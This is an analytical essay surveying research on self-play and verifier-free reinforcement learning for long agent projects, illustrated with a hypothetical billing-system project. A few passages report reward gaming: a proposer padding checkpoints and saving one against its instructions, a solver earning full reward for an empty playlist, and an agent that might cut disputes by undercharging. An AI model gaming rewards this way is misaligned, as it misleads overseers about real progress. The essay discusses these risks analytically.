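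A graded reward would recover some of the lost signal. The Decoder reports that when models fail to rebuild a program completely, their versions typically still pass at least 90% of the tests. A pass-or-fail reward gives such a version zero, the same score as no work at all. But these tests compare the new program with an existing one, and a project that an agent invents for itself has no existing version.

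*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer create the intermediate checks along with the task. It trains models in three simulated environments: ALFWorld, a household the agent explores through text; ScienceWorld, a similar environment for science tasks; and AppWorld, a set of everyday apps the agent operates by writing code.

The proposer starts by exploring, so in AppWorld it might log in to a music app and look through the user's songs. It then declares a task and carries it out. It can mark a subtask as complete, and the system then saves what has changed in the environment since the start. When the proposer finishes, it writes the final instruction and the system saves the end state too. In one published example, the proposer created a playlist, added four songs, and then wrote an instruction giving the title and the songs.

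The system next resets the environment and gives the solver only the instruction. If the proposer saved K checkpoints and the solver reaches c of them, the solver's reward is

r = 1 if its end state matches the proposer's, and c/K otherwise

A solver that reaches two of three checkpoints and then fails gets 0.67. With no checkpoints, a failure gets 0. The solver may reach the checkpoints in any order, and a checkpoint still counts if later work changes that part of the environment.

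This helps most when every attempt fails. Suppose half the failed attempts reach no checkpoint, 30% reach one of three and 20% reach two. The chance that eight failures all get the same reward is then

0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%, compared with certainty under a pass-or-fail reward. In AppWorld, checkpoints reduced the share of attempts that earned nothing from 39% to 22% by the end of training.

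The proposer earns R-Zero's reward for medium difficulty, plus 0.3 for each distinct checkpoint and 0.3 for each type of action it uses. Three checkpoints are therefore worth almost as much as perfect difficulty, so the proposer could learn to add pointless ones. In the playlist example, it saved the login as a checkpoint against its instructions, and the filter missed this. Overall, however, a larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task than in a version without checkpoints.

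The table gives success rates on each benchmark's own tests, which were not used in training. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld models have 4 billion parameters and the AppWorld model has 30 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero, adapted to these environments | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging agents | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
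| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.67% |
| Human-made tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

In AppWorld, self-play came within three points of training on human-made tasks, and combining the two did better than either alone. Self-play also saves human work. Liu and colleagues cite five months of effort to create AppWorld's data. But people also built the apps, and self-play can't start without such an environment.

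Explorer-Zero still verifies the solver's work, using the state of the environment rather than a model's vote or judgment. The adapted R-Zero comes closer to verifier-free training, because it treats the most common end state among the solver's attempts as correct. In AppWorld, training with this vote scored 47.3%, about the same as the 45.8% from comparing the solver's end state with the proposer's and giving no partial credit. Adding checkpoints to that comparison raised its score to 59.67%, so Explorer-Zero's advantage there comes from the checkpoints rather than the final check. In ALFWorld, training with the vote scored 24.3%, compared with 65.7% for training with the recorded end state, although the test sets differed slightly. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from that of practising on better-structured tasks.

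These tasks are far shorter than a project that takes weeks. The solver has at most 30 turns in the two text environments and 40 in AppWorld. Late in training, the average AppWorld proposal had about one point where later work used the result of an earlier subtask. A whole AppWorld training run took roughly 29 hours on one machine with eight processors, about one-sixteenth the length of a single 19-day attempt.

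On the billing project, this method has the same problem as example solutions, because the proposer would first have to build the system itself. Matching states would also be harder than it is for a playlist, which an app records in only one way. Two good billing systems can store the same prices in different tables, and a direct comparison would reject one of them. Checks could test behaviour instead, such as whether the system has imported every customer and can issue a refund, but somebody would have to write them.

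With partial credit, a failed attempt that reaches every checkpoint also scores the same as a success, as Liu and colleagues note. In the playlist example, the proposer saved its last checkpoint after creating the playlist but before adding any songs. A solver that reached all three checkpoints and stopped there would earn the full reward for an empty playlist. Similarly, a system could earn the full reward on a billing project without ever sending an invoice if the last checkpoint was a successful data import.

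A different remedy is to start training near the end of the task. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) places an agent late in a successful reference run, where little remains to do, and then gradually moves the starting point back towards the beginning. On the billing project, the agent might first have to complete only the manual, then both the refunds and the manual. This makes success common enough to learn from and shortens the attempts. But the method needs one successful run of each project, so it can't be used on a kind of project that no person or model has completed.

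### Whether short tasks add up to long ones

Most of these difficulties would disappear if skill on shorter work extended to longer work, which is the proponents' fourth premise. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this premise by linking school maths problems into chains. In one chain, the solver works out what a babysitter earned, multiplies it by ten to get the price of a wallet in the next problem, and uses the answer to that problem in a third. The reward depends only on the last answer.

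Unlike a bundle of unrelated tasks, a chain like this is a longer task, because an early mistake spoils everything after it. Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 82.8% of single problems. If mistakes were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chains of two, but it solved 35.1%. Carrying results forward was evidently a separate skill that accuracy on single problems did not provide.

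Motwani and colleagues then compared several ways of training the model. One was a curriculum in which the model practised first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
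| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Training on single problems hardly helped the model solve chains of problems. Training only on the longest chains hardly helped either, probably because the model solved too few of them to learn much. The curriculum roughly tripled accuracy on five-problem chains, and the model solved some eight-problem chains for the first time, without having trained on any of that length. It still failed nine out of ten five-problem chains.

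The model also improved at some other kinds of reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on the same school problems. Accuracy on a set of logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. These results modestly support the view that there is some general skill at long tasks, and that models can learn it from short problems if training joins them together.

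Motwani and colleagues also explain why it matters to train on short chains before long ones. In a simplified model of their method, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the number of attempts times the solve rate. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the solve rate for a chain of H steps is 0.8^H. Going from 10 steps to 30 multiplies the number of attempts needed for the same signal by about 87. If the model instead masters each length before a step is added, the number grows only in proportion to H, so it triples. The argument assumes that the model remembers how to solve shorter chains and that training can score success at every length. Chained maths problems meet the second condition because each problem has a known answer.

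In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) later found the same difficulty with skills that a model learns separately. They trained models either on single operations on lists and similar data structures, or on sequences of such operations. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task, while training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on sequences. The gap between the two training methods was larger for tasks that switch between operations than for tasks that repeat one, and was largest for tasks that split into branches and later merge.

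On those branching tasks, every version of the model handled single operations almost perfectly. Yet the accuracy of the version trained on single operations fell quickly to near zero as complete tasks got longer. Training on complete tasks helped a great deal, but accuracy still dropped sharply with length. The billing project branches in the same way, because the tax rules, customer records and discounts are separate parts of the work that every invoice has to combine correctly.

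*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports that a model whose initial training included only planning tasks of one to five steps solved 93% of such tasks when it had eight tries. It solved 0.83% of tasks with six to eight steps and none of the longer ones.

A harness, the software that runs a model and manages its calls, can make combining skills easier. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies harnesses in which a main model divides a task and hands the parts to fresh calls of the model. Each call gets a short, familiar problem, and only the main model has to learn how to divide the work. Reinforcement learning on an easier task taught the main model this skill, which carried over to longer tasks that divide in a similar way. This is encouraging for proponents, because many business projects resemble one another in outline. It leaves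 open how a model would learn a way of dividing work that none of its practice tasks used.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which practice on short tasks is enough. The same rules must govern every step, so that any stretch of the long task is a valid shorter task that the same verifier can check. Parts of the billing project come close to this. Importing the records of 2,000 customers is much like importing 20, and producing a year of invoices means repeating similar work each month.

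Early design decisions are hard to check when they are made. In the first week, an agent might choose a way of storing prices that later rules out the old customers' discounts. A check on that week's work alone would miss the mistake unless it already included those discounts. Finding out what the customer needs is also hard to check early, because an interview with the bookkeeper can seem thorough and still miss the one question that matters. An agent could practise these skills on short projects, but such projects rarely last long enough for a poor decision to cause trouble.

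The hope is therefore to train agents on whole projects that gradually get longer, instead of on the parts. *CrossEnv* (2026) does this for business software. Its agent starts with tasks in a single environment, moves on to two and then several environments in one field of business, and later works across fields and with a user. Programs check the tool outputs and final states at every level, so the curriculum relies on verifiers. A verifier-free version would need a judge that stayed reliable as the projects grew.

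### When an agent builds on its own errors

Length causes trouble within each attempt too. The simplest model of run drift treats every step as an independent risk. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that an agent with accuracy p on each step, and no way to fix mistakes, completes a task of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps with probability s. At 99% accuracy, its 50% horizon is about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693. A gain that would look trivial on a test of single steps makes the horizon ten times as long, which helps explain how time horizons can grow quickly while scores on short tests barely move.

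The calculation assumes constant accuracy, but the same paper reports that accuracy can fall during a run. In its experiment, models received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, was less than 50% likely to complete 15 turns without an error.

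To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the answers in the record of earlier turns with wrong ones, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began. Much larger models performed well with a long, correct record but still did worse when it contained mistakes.

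Models that reason before answering did better. When Qwen3 models reasoned, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. These tasks are synthetic, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on them necessary but not sufficient for long projects. The type of task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite result with a simple counter, in one family of models that did not reason first.

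Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect of earlier errors either. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on difficult problems, sometimes showing them an incorrect solution and telling them to check it before writing their own. Seeing the incorrect solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and a clear warning that it was wrong did not prevent the drop. On one set of competition problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. Its answers also got gradually worse when it repeatedly revised them, whereas a majority vote over fresh attempts improved.

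The strongest models in that study lost much less. On the same problems, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. On another set, though, GPT-5 dropped from 91.1% to 84.8%.

In the running-total task, the reasoning models did not look back at their earlier answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect them. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, made their models engage with the faulty work. An agent on the billing project also has to engage with its earlier work, because in the third week it is extending code from the first.

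Other experiments suggest that recovering from errors gets harder as they accumulate. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), average performance fell by between 10% and 62% after mistakes appeared in the conversation, and more mistakes did more damage. Models also became more confident after seeing the earlier answers. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small agents that repeat an action they have just seen fail. It cites an analysis of software repairs in which the error rate was about seven times as high when the failed attempt was still visible. Clearing the record of earlier attempts removes this influence, but also the information about what went wrong.

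Long runs can fail abruptly as well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of strange behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model's memory filling up.

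### Does the risk of failure rise during a task?

METR's time-horizon data cover more realistic work, but researchers disagree about what they imply. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Its 50% horizon would then be a half-life. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord replaced this with the view that the risk falls as a task continues. If so, an agent that got through the first week of a project would be less likely to fail in the third week than it had been in the first.

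*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that an agent's hourly risk of failure falls as it works on a task. Suppose an agent soon fails on half of all tasks and rarely fails on the rest. Its successes on long tasks will come almost entirely from the second group, so the hourly risk will seem to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within every task.

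Repeated attempts at the same tasks help test whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed at a ten-hour task twice in a row as to succeed at a twenty-hour task once. If the risk is higher in the second ten hours than in the first, the two ten-hour successes should be more likely. Zhao found this pattern, consistent with rising risk, for all five of the most capable models in METR's earlier data, including o3 and GPT-5. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of falling risk for any model.

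The evidence from METR's later data is weaker. In the most careful comparison, three of five leading models clearly showed the rising pattern. When Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing people, none of ten did. The result also assumes that a long task is a short one that continues, and METR's data can't test that assumption. Risk may instead stay level within a task, while the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need. Either way, a forecast for three-week tasks based on a model's record on two-day ones would be too optimistic.

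### How well agents repair their mistakes

Agents can also notice and fix their own errors, an ability the simplest calculations leave out. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using computers and websites. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, including 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks. A typical repair took two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%.

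One error also didn't always lead to more. After an agent had repaired an error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same kind, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different kind. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or they may have repaired more errors of the same kind because that kind was easier to fix.

In Duan and colleagues' runs with errors, agents completed the task 60% of the time when they fixed every error, 18% when they fixed only some and 20.6% when they fixed none, so partial repair was of little use. This is a problem for long projects, which have many errors. If an agent independently fixed each error 65.9% of the time, it would fix all of ten errors in only about 1.5% of runs. To fix all ten in half of its runs, it would have to fix each error about 93% of the time. The odds are better in real projects, because many errors do little harm and later testing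 can expose others, but the figures suggest that an agent can fix most of its errors and still fail to finish most long runs.

Training could target this ability. When the reward depends on finished work, runs that recover from an error get more reward than runs that don't, so reinforcement learning should strengthen the habit of checking. *ReflectPO* (2026) trains for this by comparing how different continuations of a run turn out. It also cites evidence that agents are worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. In self-play without a verifier, a judge from the same model might also miss those errors and reward the run.

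Software can make repair easier. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both the agent's record and the state of its environment at intervals, so the agent can return to a point before an error and try again using information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates and partial progress on long engineering assignments. It also makes it easier to discard a misleading record without losing the lesson in it. But the agent must first realise that something is wrong, and restoring a checkpoint can't undo actions that have already affected the outside world, such as sending an invoice to a customer.

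The quick repairs that Duan and colleagues recorded often followed visible signs of trouble, such as text in the wrong field. If the agent makes a wrong assumption about the old customers' discounts, the code still runs and the invoices still add up, so it may learn of the mistake only when the bookkeeper sees the first bills.

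## What information self-play needs from outside

How far self-play can go depends on how much of a long project a model can work out for itself, without learning from the people and systems involved. To answer this, proponents and sceptics both look to AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

### What carries over from Go

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and saw no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who would win. Before each move, a search explored about 1,600 continuations and produced better probabilities, π. Training then reduced

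(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves and z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) The first term makes the network better at predicting winners. The second makes its immediate choice of move more like the choice it reaches after searching.

AlphaGo Zero generated its own games, but its designers supplied the rules, which determined the legal moves, the board position after each move, and whether the outcome z was +1 (a win) or −1 (a loss). The program therefore had a perfect verifier. Its success is good evidence that a program can learn from practice it generates, but no evidence that it can grade that practice itself.

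Some of the method carries over to ordinary work. A copy of the program is always an opponent of the right strength, so practice gets harder as the program improves. R-Zero's proposer is meant to have the same effect. A model also tends to do better when it spends longer on a problem, so it can learn from its own slower work. J-Zero applies this by ranking an answer assembled from subtasks above one written in a single pass.

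AlphaGo Zero's search is much harder to transfer to projects that take weeks. It could look ahead because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows each move, but an agent writing a report has no such rules for predicting what a finance director will do after reading it. A report also has no final position to score, and a product that reviewers like may still not sell.

Go players can also see the whole state of the game. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, although finding that move can take enormous computation. Everything AlphaGo Zero learned followed from the rules it started with, but the billing agent can't work out the old customers' discounts from the information it has.

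### The closed-loop argument

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, state this limit formally. Let X be what the model needs to learn and Pₜ its parameters after round t. The model generates training data from Pₜ with some random sampling, and training on that data produces Pₜ₊₁. If no other signal about X enters the loop, then

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, by which no amount of processing can add information about something the processor never observes.

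Suppose one of 16 old customers gets a discount and the model has no idea which. Identifying the customer takes four bits of information. The model could get all four by asking the bookkeeper one question, but it would get none from a million rounds of practice on invented companies.

A closed loop could still improve a model, because mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to use information. By this measure, someone who has just read the rules of Go has as much information about the best moves as a champion. The inequality rules out learning facts that the parameters don't contain, but it doesn't limit how well a model can learn to use the facts it has. It also stops applying once relevant information enters from outside, such as a document, a correct answer or a question that somebody else wrote.

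### Measuring what is left to learn

A more useful measure would count only what a model with limited computing power could learn from its data. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose one. Among all the models P that fit within a given budget of parameters and computation, they take the one that minimises

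|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here X is the data the loop produces. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to encode the data using the model. At the minimum, the first term is the learnable information, and the second is whatever still looks random to a model of that size.

If a thousand invoices all have the same total, both terms are small. If the totals are random, the second term is large but there is nothing to learn. If the totals follow complicated tax rules, the first term is large, because a model has to contain the rules to predict the totals. The same totals can be effectively random for a small model and predictable for a bigger one.

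This definition explains how self-play can help without new facts. A proposer can easily multiply two large primes and ask a solver to recover them from the product, which is far harder. The product contains the same information as the primes in the ordinary sense, but recovering them takes skills that multiplying doesn't. If the task is too hard for the solver, however, it looks like noise and the solver learns nothing from it.

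Liu and colleagues tested the idea on Absolute Zero's three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a known output, and writing a program from examples of its behaviour. To estimate learnable information, they measured how much better a fully trained model predicted each piece of data than the same model had on first seeing it, then added up the differences. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and program-writing tasks contained much more of it than the other two kinds. As solvers got larger, the estimate rose and then fell, which they attribute to the largest models memorising the data instead of finding its structure.

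In a second experiment, the researchers tracked the estimate through repeated self-play. It fluctuated instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks settled into a few patterns. The researchers recommend enlarging the model as it learns, making the proposer and judge keep pace with the solver, and having the system seek out new information. They did not build a system with these features, so the experiments support their explanation of the problem more than their proposed fixes. They also acknowledge that the measure is new, that few others have validated it, and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

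Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, which compares each round of training data with the previous one. They train a small language model of 160 million parameters on the questions and answers of round t − 1, then measure how badly it predicts the text of each round. The gain is

Cₜ = (average prediction error on round t) − (average prediction error on round t − 1)

If the new round resembles the old one, the gain is near zero. If the small model fitted the earlier data perfectly, the gain would equal a standard measure of the distance between the two rounds plus the change in variety from the old round to the new one.

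The researchers ran a basic self-play loop on maths problems for 15 rounds. The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43% at round 4. By round 15, accuracy had fallen to about 29%, and the number of different correct solutions per problem in eight attempts had fallen from 2.6 to 1.4. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way with a different base model and in a run on programming tasks.

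Across six training methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after it had stayed below that level for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15 and 47.2% for the best copies chosen with the test answers. The gain is computed without any correct answers, so this result is an exception to the collapse experiments, where finding the right moment to stop required outside grades.

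However, the signal measures novelty, not truth. A loop that made a new mistake every round would have a high gain, as would one that alternated between two old sets of tasks. When the researchers switched a run from maths to programming without refitting the small model, the warning came two rounds after the peak. They did not test the method with a learned judge, which a billing manual would need.

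These results don't directly confirm the closed-loop argument either. The basic loop marked answers against the true ones, so outside information entered every round, yet the model still got worse. Its training had narrowed to a shrinking set of solutions, and accurate marking was not enough to widen it again. A better test came after the full method had stopped, when adding maths questions from public collections, without their answers, raised the average score from 53.6 to 55.7. The model supplied its own solutions, so outside questions helped somewhat even without answers.

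### How much may be there already

Before those outside questions were added, the full method had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's maths average from 42.6 to 53.6 using questions the model wrote and majority votes on the answers. The model apparently had a lot of ability it wasn't using reliably. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which reinforcement learning with a verifier mainly strengthened reasoning that the original model could already produce.

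Proponents can make the same case about long projects. A language model's training data includes project plans, bug reports, code reviews and accounts of failed software launches, so the model probably has some ability to plan, keep notes, test work before handing it over and recognize an incomplete brief. If long projects fail mainly because agents do these things inconsistently, training only has to make agents more consistent, which the closed-loop inequality does not rule out.

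The proponents' best answer to the argument from information is that self-play can strengthen planning habits the model already has. But the judge can reward good planning only if it recognises it. A plan for a billing system may look thorough and still have the wrong person approving refunds. If the judge misses that error, training won't make better plans more common.

### Work that nobody can replay

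Dwarkesh Patel argues that training needs both a reliable outside check and what he calls grindability, the ability to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. His first example is using websites, where he says progress had been slower than in coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. A lab can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to repair, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout.

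His harder examples are building a business, winning a court case, helping a candidate win an election and trading profitably. All of them eventually produce a result, but it may take months or years. GRPO would also need several attempts to compare, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. Conditions also change, so a strategy that won last time may not win again.

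Patel thinks this matters because models learn inefficiently. He estimates that in training they learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person. A lawyer can improve after a few trials, but a model would need far more trials than any court could hear.

The billing project lies between these cases. A lab can copy the software and its records, so a thousand agents could import the same customers. But the bookkeeper can explain the business for the first time only once, and the lab can't reset a customer who has received a wrong invoice. The parts that a lab can replay are mostly the parts that tests can check.

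### Worlds that models build

Patel accepts that models could write the simulators for ordinary software. Building faithful copies of Slack or Gmail takes a lot of human labour, but he expects rapid progress in computer use once models can do it well. Building the copies would also be useful coding practice for the models.

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes whole environments as Python programs. Each program defines a starting state, what each action does and a rule for awarding points. The same model then acts as the solver in the environment. A task gate discards programs that don't run.

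SPADE's reward for the proposer partly solves a problem from the long-task case, where repeated failure doesn't show whether a task is hard or impossible. The proposer writes a hint for each environment, and the solver tries the environment with and without it. The difference is

regret = (average score with the hint) − (average score without it)

In one published example, the solver averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is zero if the task is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the solver has already mastered it. The final reward combines regret with a bonus for environments that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time.

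The researchers trained models on these invented games and tested them on maths, science, coding and logic puzzles. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks for a model with 30 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Best fixed set of environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of past environments | 53.2 |
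| SPADE | 58.3 |

The row without outside documents is the most relevant to the closed-loop argument. In the full system, the proposer reads a fresh sample from 15,000 mathematical and scientific documents as it writes each environment. The documents supply subjects and ideas, but not answers. Without them, the gain over the untrained model fell from 8.1 points to 3.3. The closed loop still improved the model, but it ran out of new material much sooner. The environments became nearly identical, and late in the run the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

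SPADE also improved the agent's use of software tools. For these tasks, the proposer writes a set of simulated tools, a database, and three to five user instructions, each with a check on the resulting data. Scores rose most, by 13.9 points, on a benchmark that closely resembles this format, and least, by 3.6 points, on one where the agent serves a customer. Because the proposer writes the user's instructions in advance, the agent gets little practice asking customers for details they left out.

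*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write tasks that another completes about half the time. Although the system is described as an environment simulator, its environment mostly produces tasks and something to mark them against, such as the correct software command or a reference answer. A 7-billion-parameter agent improved by up to 40.3 points on five benchmarks. It also did better than an agent trained on 3.3 times as much fixed data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. These results support adapting tasks to the learner, as R-Zero and Explorer-Zero do, but they provide little evidence about simulating a customer.

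Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a proposer can't write an environment more complex than its base model can express. In a simulated business, the customers also behave as the model predicts. If it predicts that people read manuals, its simulated customers will read them, and the solver will learn to rely on that. A lab can compare a copy of Gmail with the real one, but it has nothing to compare with a simulation of an election that hasn't happened.

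An agent could still learn how to find things out in invented worlds. If a thousand invented companies each have different unwritten rules, a solver will do better by asking about them than by guessing, since its guesses will usually be wrong. Whether it would still ask effectively when a real bookkeeper answers vaguely or forgets a customer depends on how varied the invented bookkeepers were.

### Learning from real use

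Patel proposes letting models learn from the work they do for customers. He estimates that a lab uses 30% to 50% of its computing power to serve users, and argues that this work reveals the most valuable information: what is happening inside organisations, what people use the model for and which mistakes it makes there. Labs currently use little of this information to update the model's parameters.

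Optimists think a model may be able to learn a job without changing its parameters. New employees often take six months to become productive, and a model with a large enough working memory could hold six months of experience. Patel replies that such a memory can't grow indefinitely across millions of users, and that people evidently compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere.

Real use would supply the missing facts, but it is hard to turn into rewards. Each customer wants one billing system, so a lab would not have eight attempts at the same project to compare. It would have to compare different projects, and a success on an easy one might score higher than a more impressive near miss on a hard one. Feedback also arrives late, since a wrong cancellation rule may do no harm until a customer cancels.

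David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards drawn from measurable events. A health assistant's reward might combine a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor's might depend on exam results. People can also provide feedback if they report consequences, such as whether a cake they ate tasted good.

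Silver and Sutton object to rewards from experts who rate an action without seeing its results, because an agent trained on such ratings can't discover a good strategy that the experts undervalue. The same objection applies to a model that rates its own manual before anyone has tried to use it. Their essay therefore supports learning from experience but weakens the case for grading without verifiers, even though Silver is the researcher most closely associated with self-play's greatest success.

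For the billing system, suitable measurements might include the number of disputed invoices, the time customers take to pay and the hours the bookkeeper spends on corrections. These would add information that no judge inside the loop has. They would need care, since an agent could reduce disputes by undercharging everyone. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count, which again depends on people outside the loop.

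### Practice on checkable tasks

Another approach is to train models on tasks with reliable checks and count on the skills carrying over to work that lacks such checks. This avoids both self-grading and waiting for customers. Patel doubts the skills will carry over far enough. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse when they have to handle longer texts than they saw in training. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

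*AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on records of long attempts at machine learning and programming tasks, then tested it on research questions as well. A teacher model first turned code repositories and programming contests into tasks with automatic scores. A teacher agent then worked on each task for hours, sometimes making hundreds of tool calls, and saw its score after every submission.

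The researchers kept any record whose final result was good, even if it contained failed experiments and abandoned ideas. In training, the model saw the failures but learned to imitate only the decisions that moved the work forward, such as diagnosing a fault or changing strategy. This is imitation of a teacher, not self-play, but it tests the assumption behind both methods that persistence and self-correction are general skills.

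Qian and colleagues describe the improvement over a long attempt as roughly the average gain per productive round multiplied by the number of productive rounds. On a set of open-ended programming problems, AREX-2 scored 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, stopped improving at 44.7 after two hours.

The test of transfer used BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The new training records included no research tasks, and the agent never learned during an attempt whether its answer was right. It decided for itself whether to accept the answer, refine it or start again. Its accuracy was 64.8% with an average of 47 turns per question and rose to 84.0% with an average of 143. An earlier model from the same group, trained on the same research data but without the new records, scored more than 12 points lower at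 a similar number of turns, despite having 122 billion parameters.

That comparison is suggestive, but AREX-2 started from a newer base model, which may account for some or all of its lead. The researchers did not test this by training the newer base model on the old data alone. BrowseComp's questions also have short, correct answers. The result shows a model improving its work without feedback, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that the skill extends to a report that experts disagree about.

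A separate experiment relevant to the idea of latent skill measured how often the agent won a medal on a benchmark of machine learning competitions.

| Model and support | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.8% |
| With general advice in its context | 41.2% |
| With task-specific advice and more rounds | 68.2% |
| AREX-2 with the same advice, fewer rounds | 75.8% |
| AREX-2 with the same advice and more rounds | 81.8% |

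About three quarters of the total improvement came without changing the model's parameters. The untrained model could evidently do much more than its first score suggested, which is consistent with the proponents' reply. But some of the help came from outside, because the task-specific advice came from a search for related information. With advice and rounds held equal, training added 13.6 points. The competitions also took at most 12 hours of running time and gave the agent data on which to test its ideas, so they differ greatly from three weeks with a bookkeeper.

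### Thirty hours without a goal

An agent can also gather outside information without a task or reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, an MIT study, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no goal, and the system prompted it to continue whenever it stopped.

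The island had hills, platforms, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock. Every hour, the researchers' system put the objects back in their places and cleared the agent's working context, leaving only its saved notes. The agents climbed, built towers, spelled out names in cubes and tried a version of bowling. Almost all of them found that throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes.

Each experienced agent then had an hour to pursue each of four goals, as did fresh copies without notes. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the fresh ones 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents and two of the fresh ones built more than two five-block towers, which requires extra cubes. The experienced agents also did better at throwing a block onto the high point, but not at building the tallest tower.

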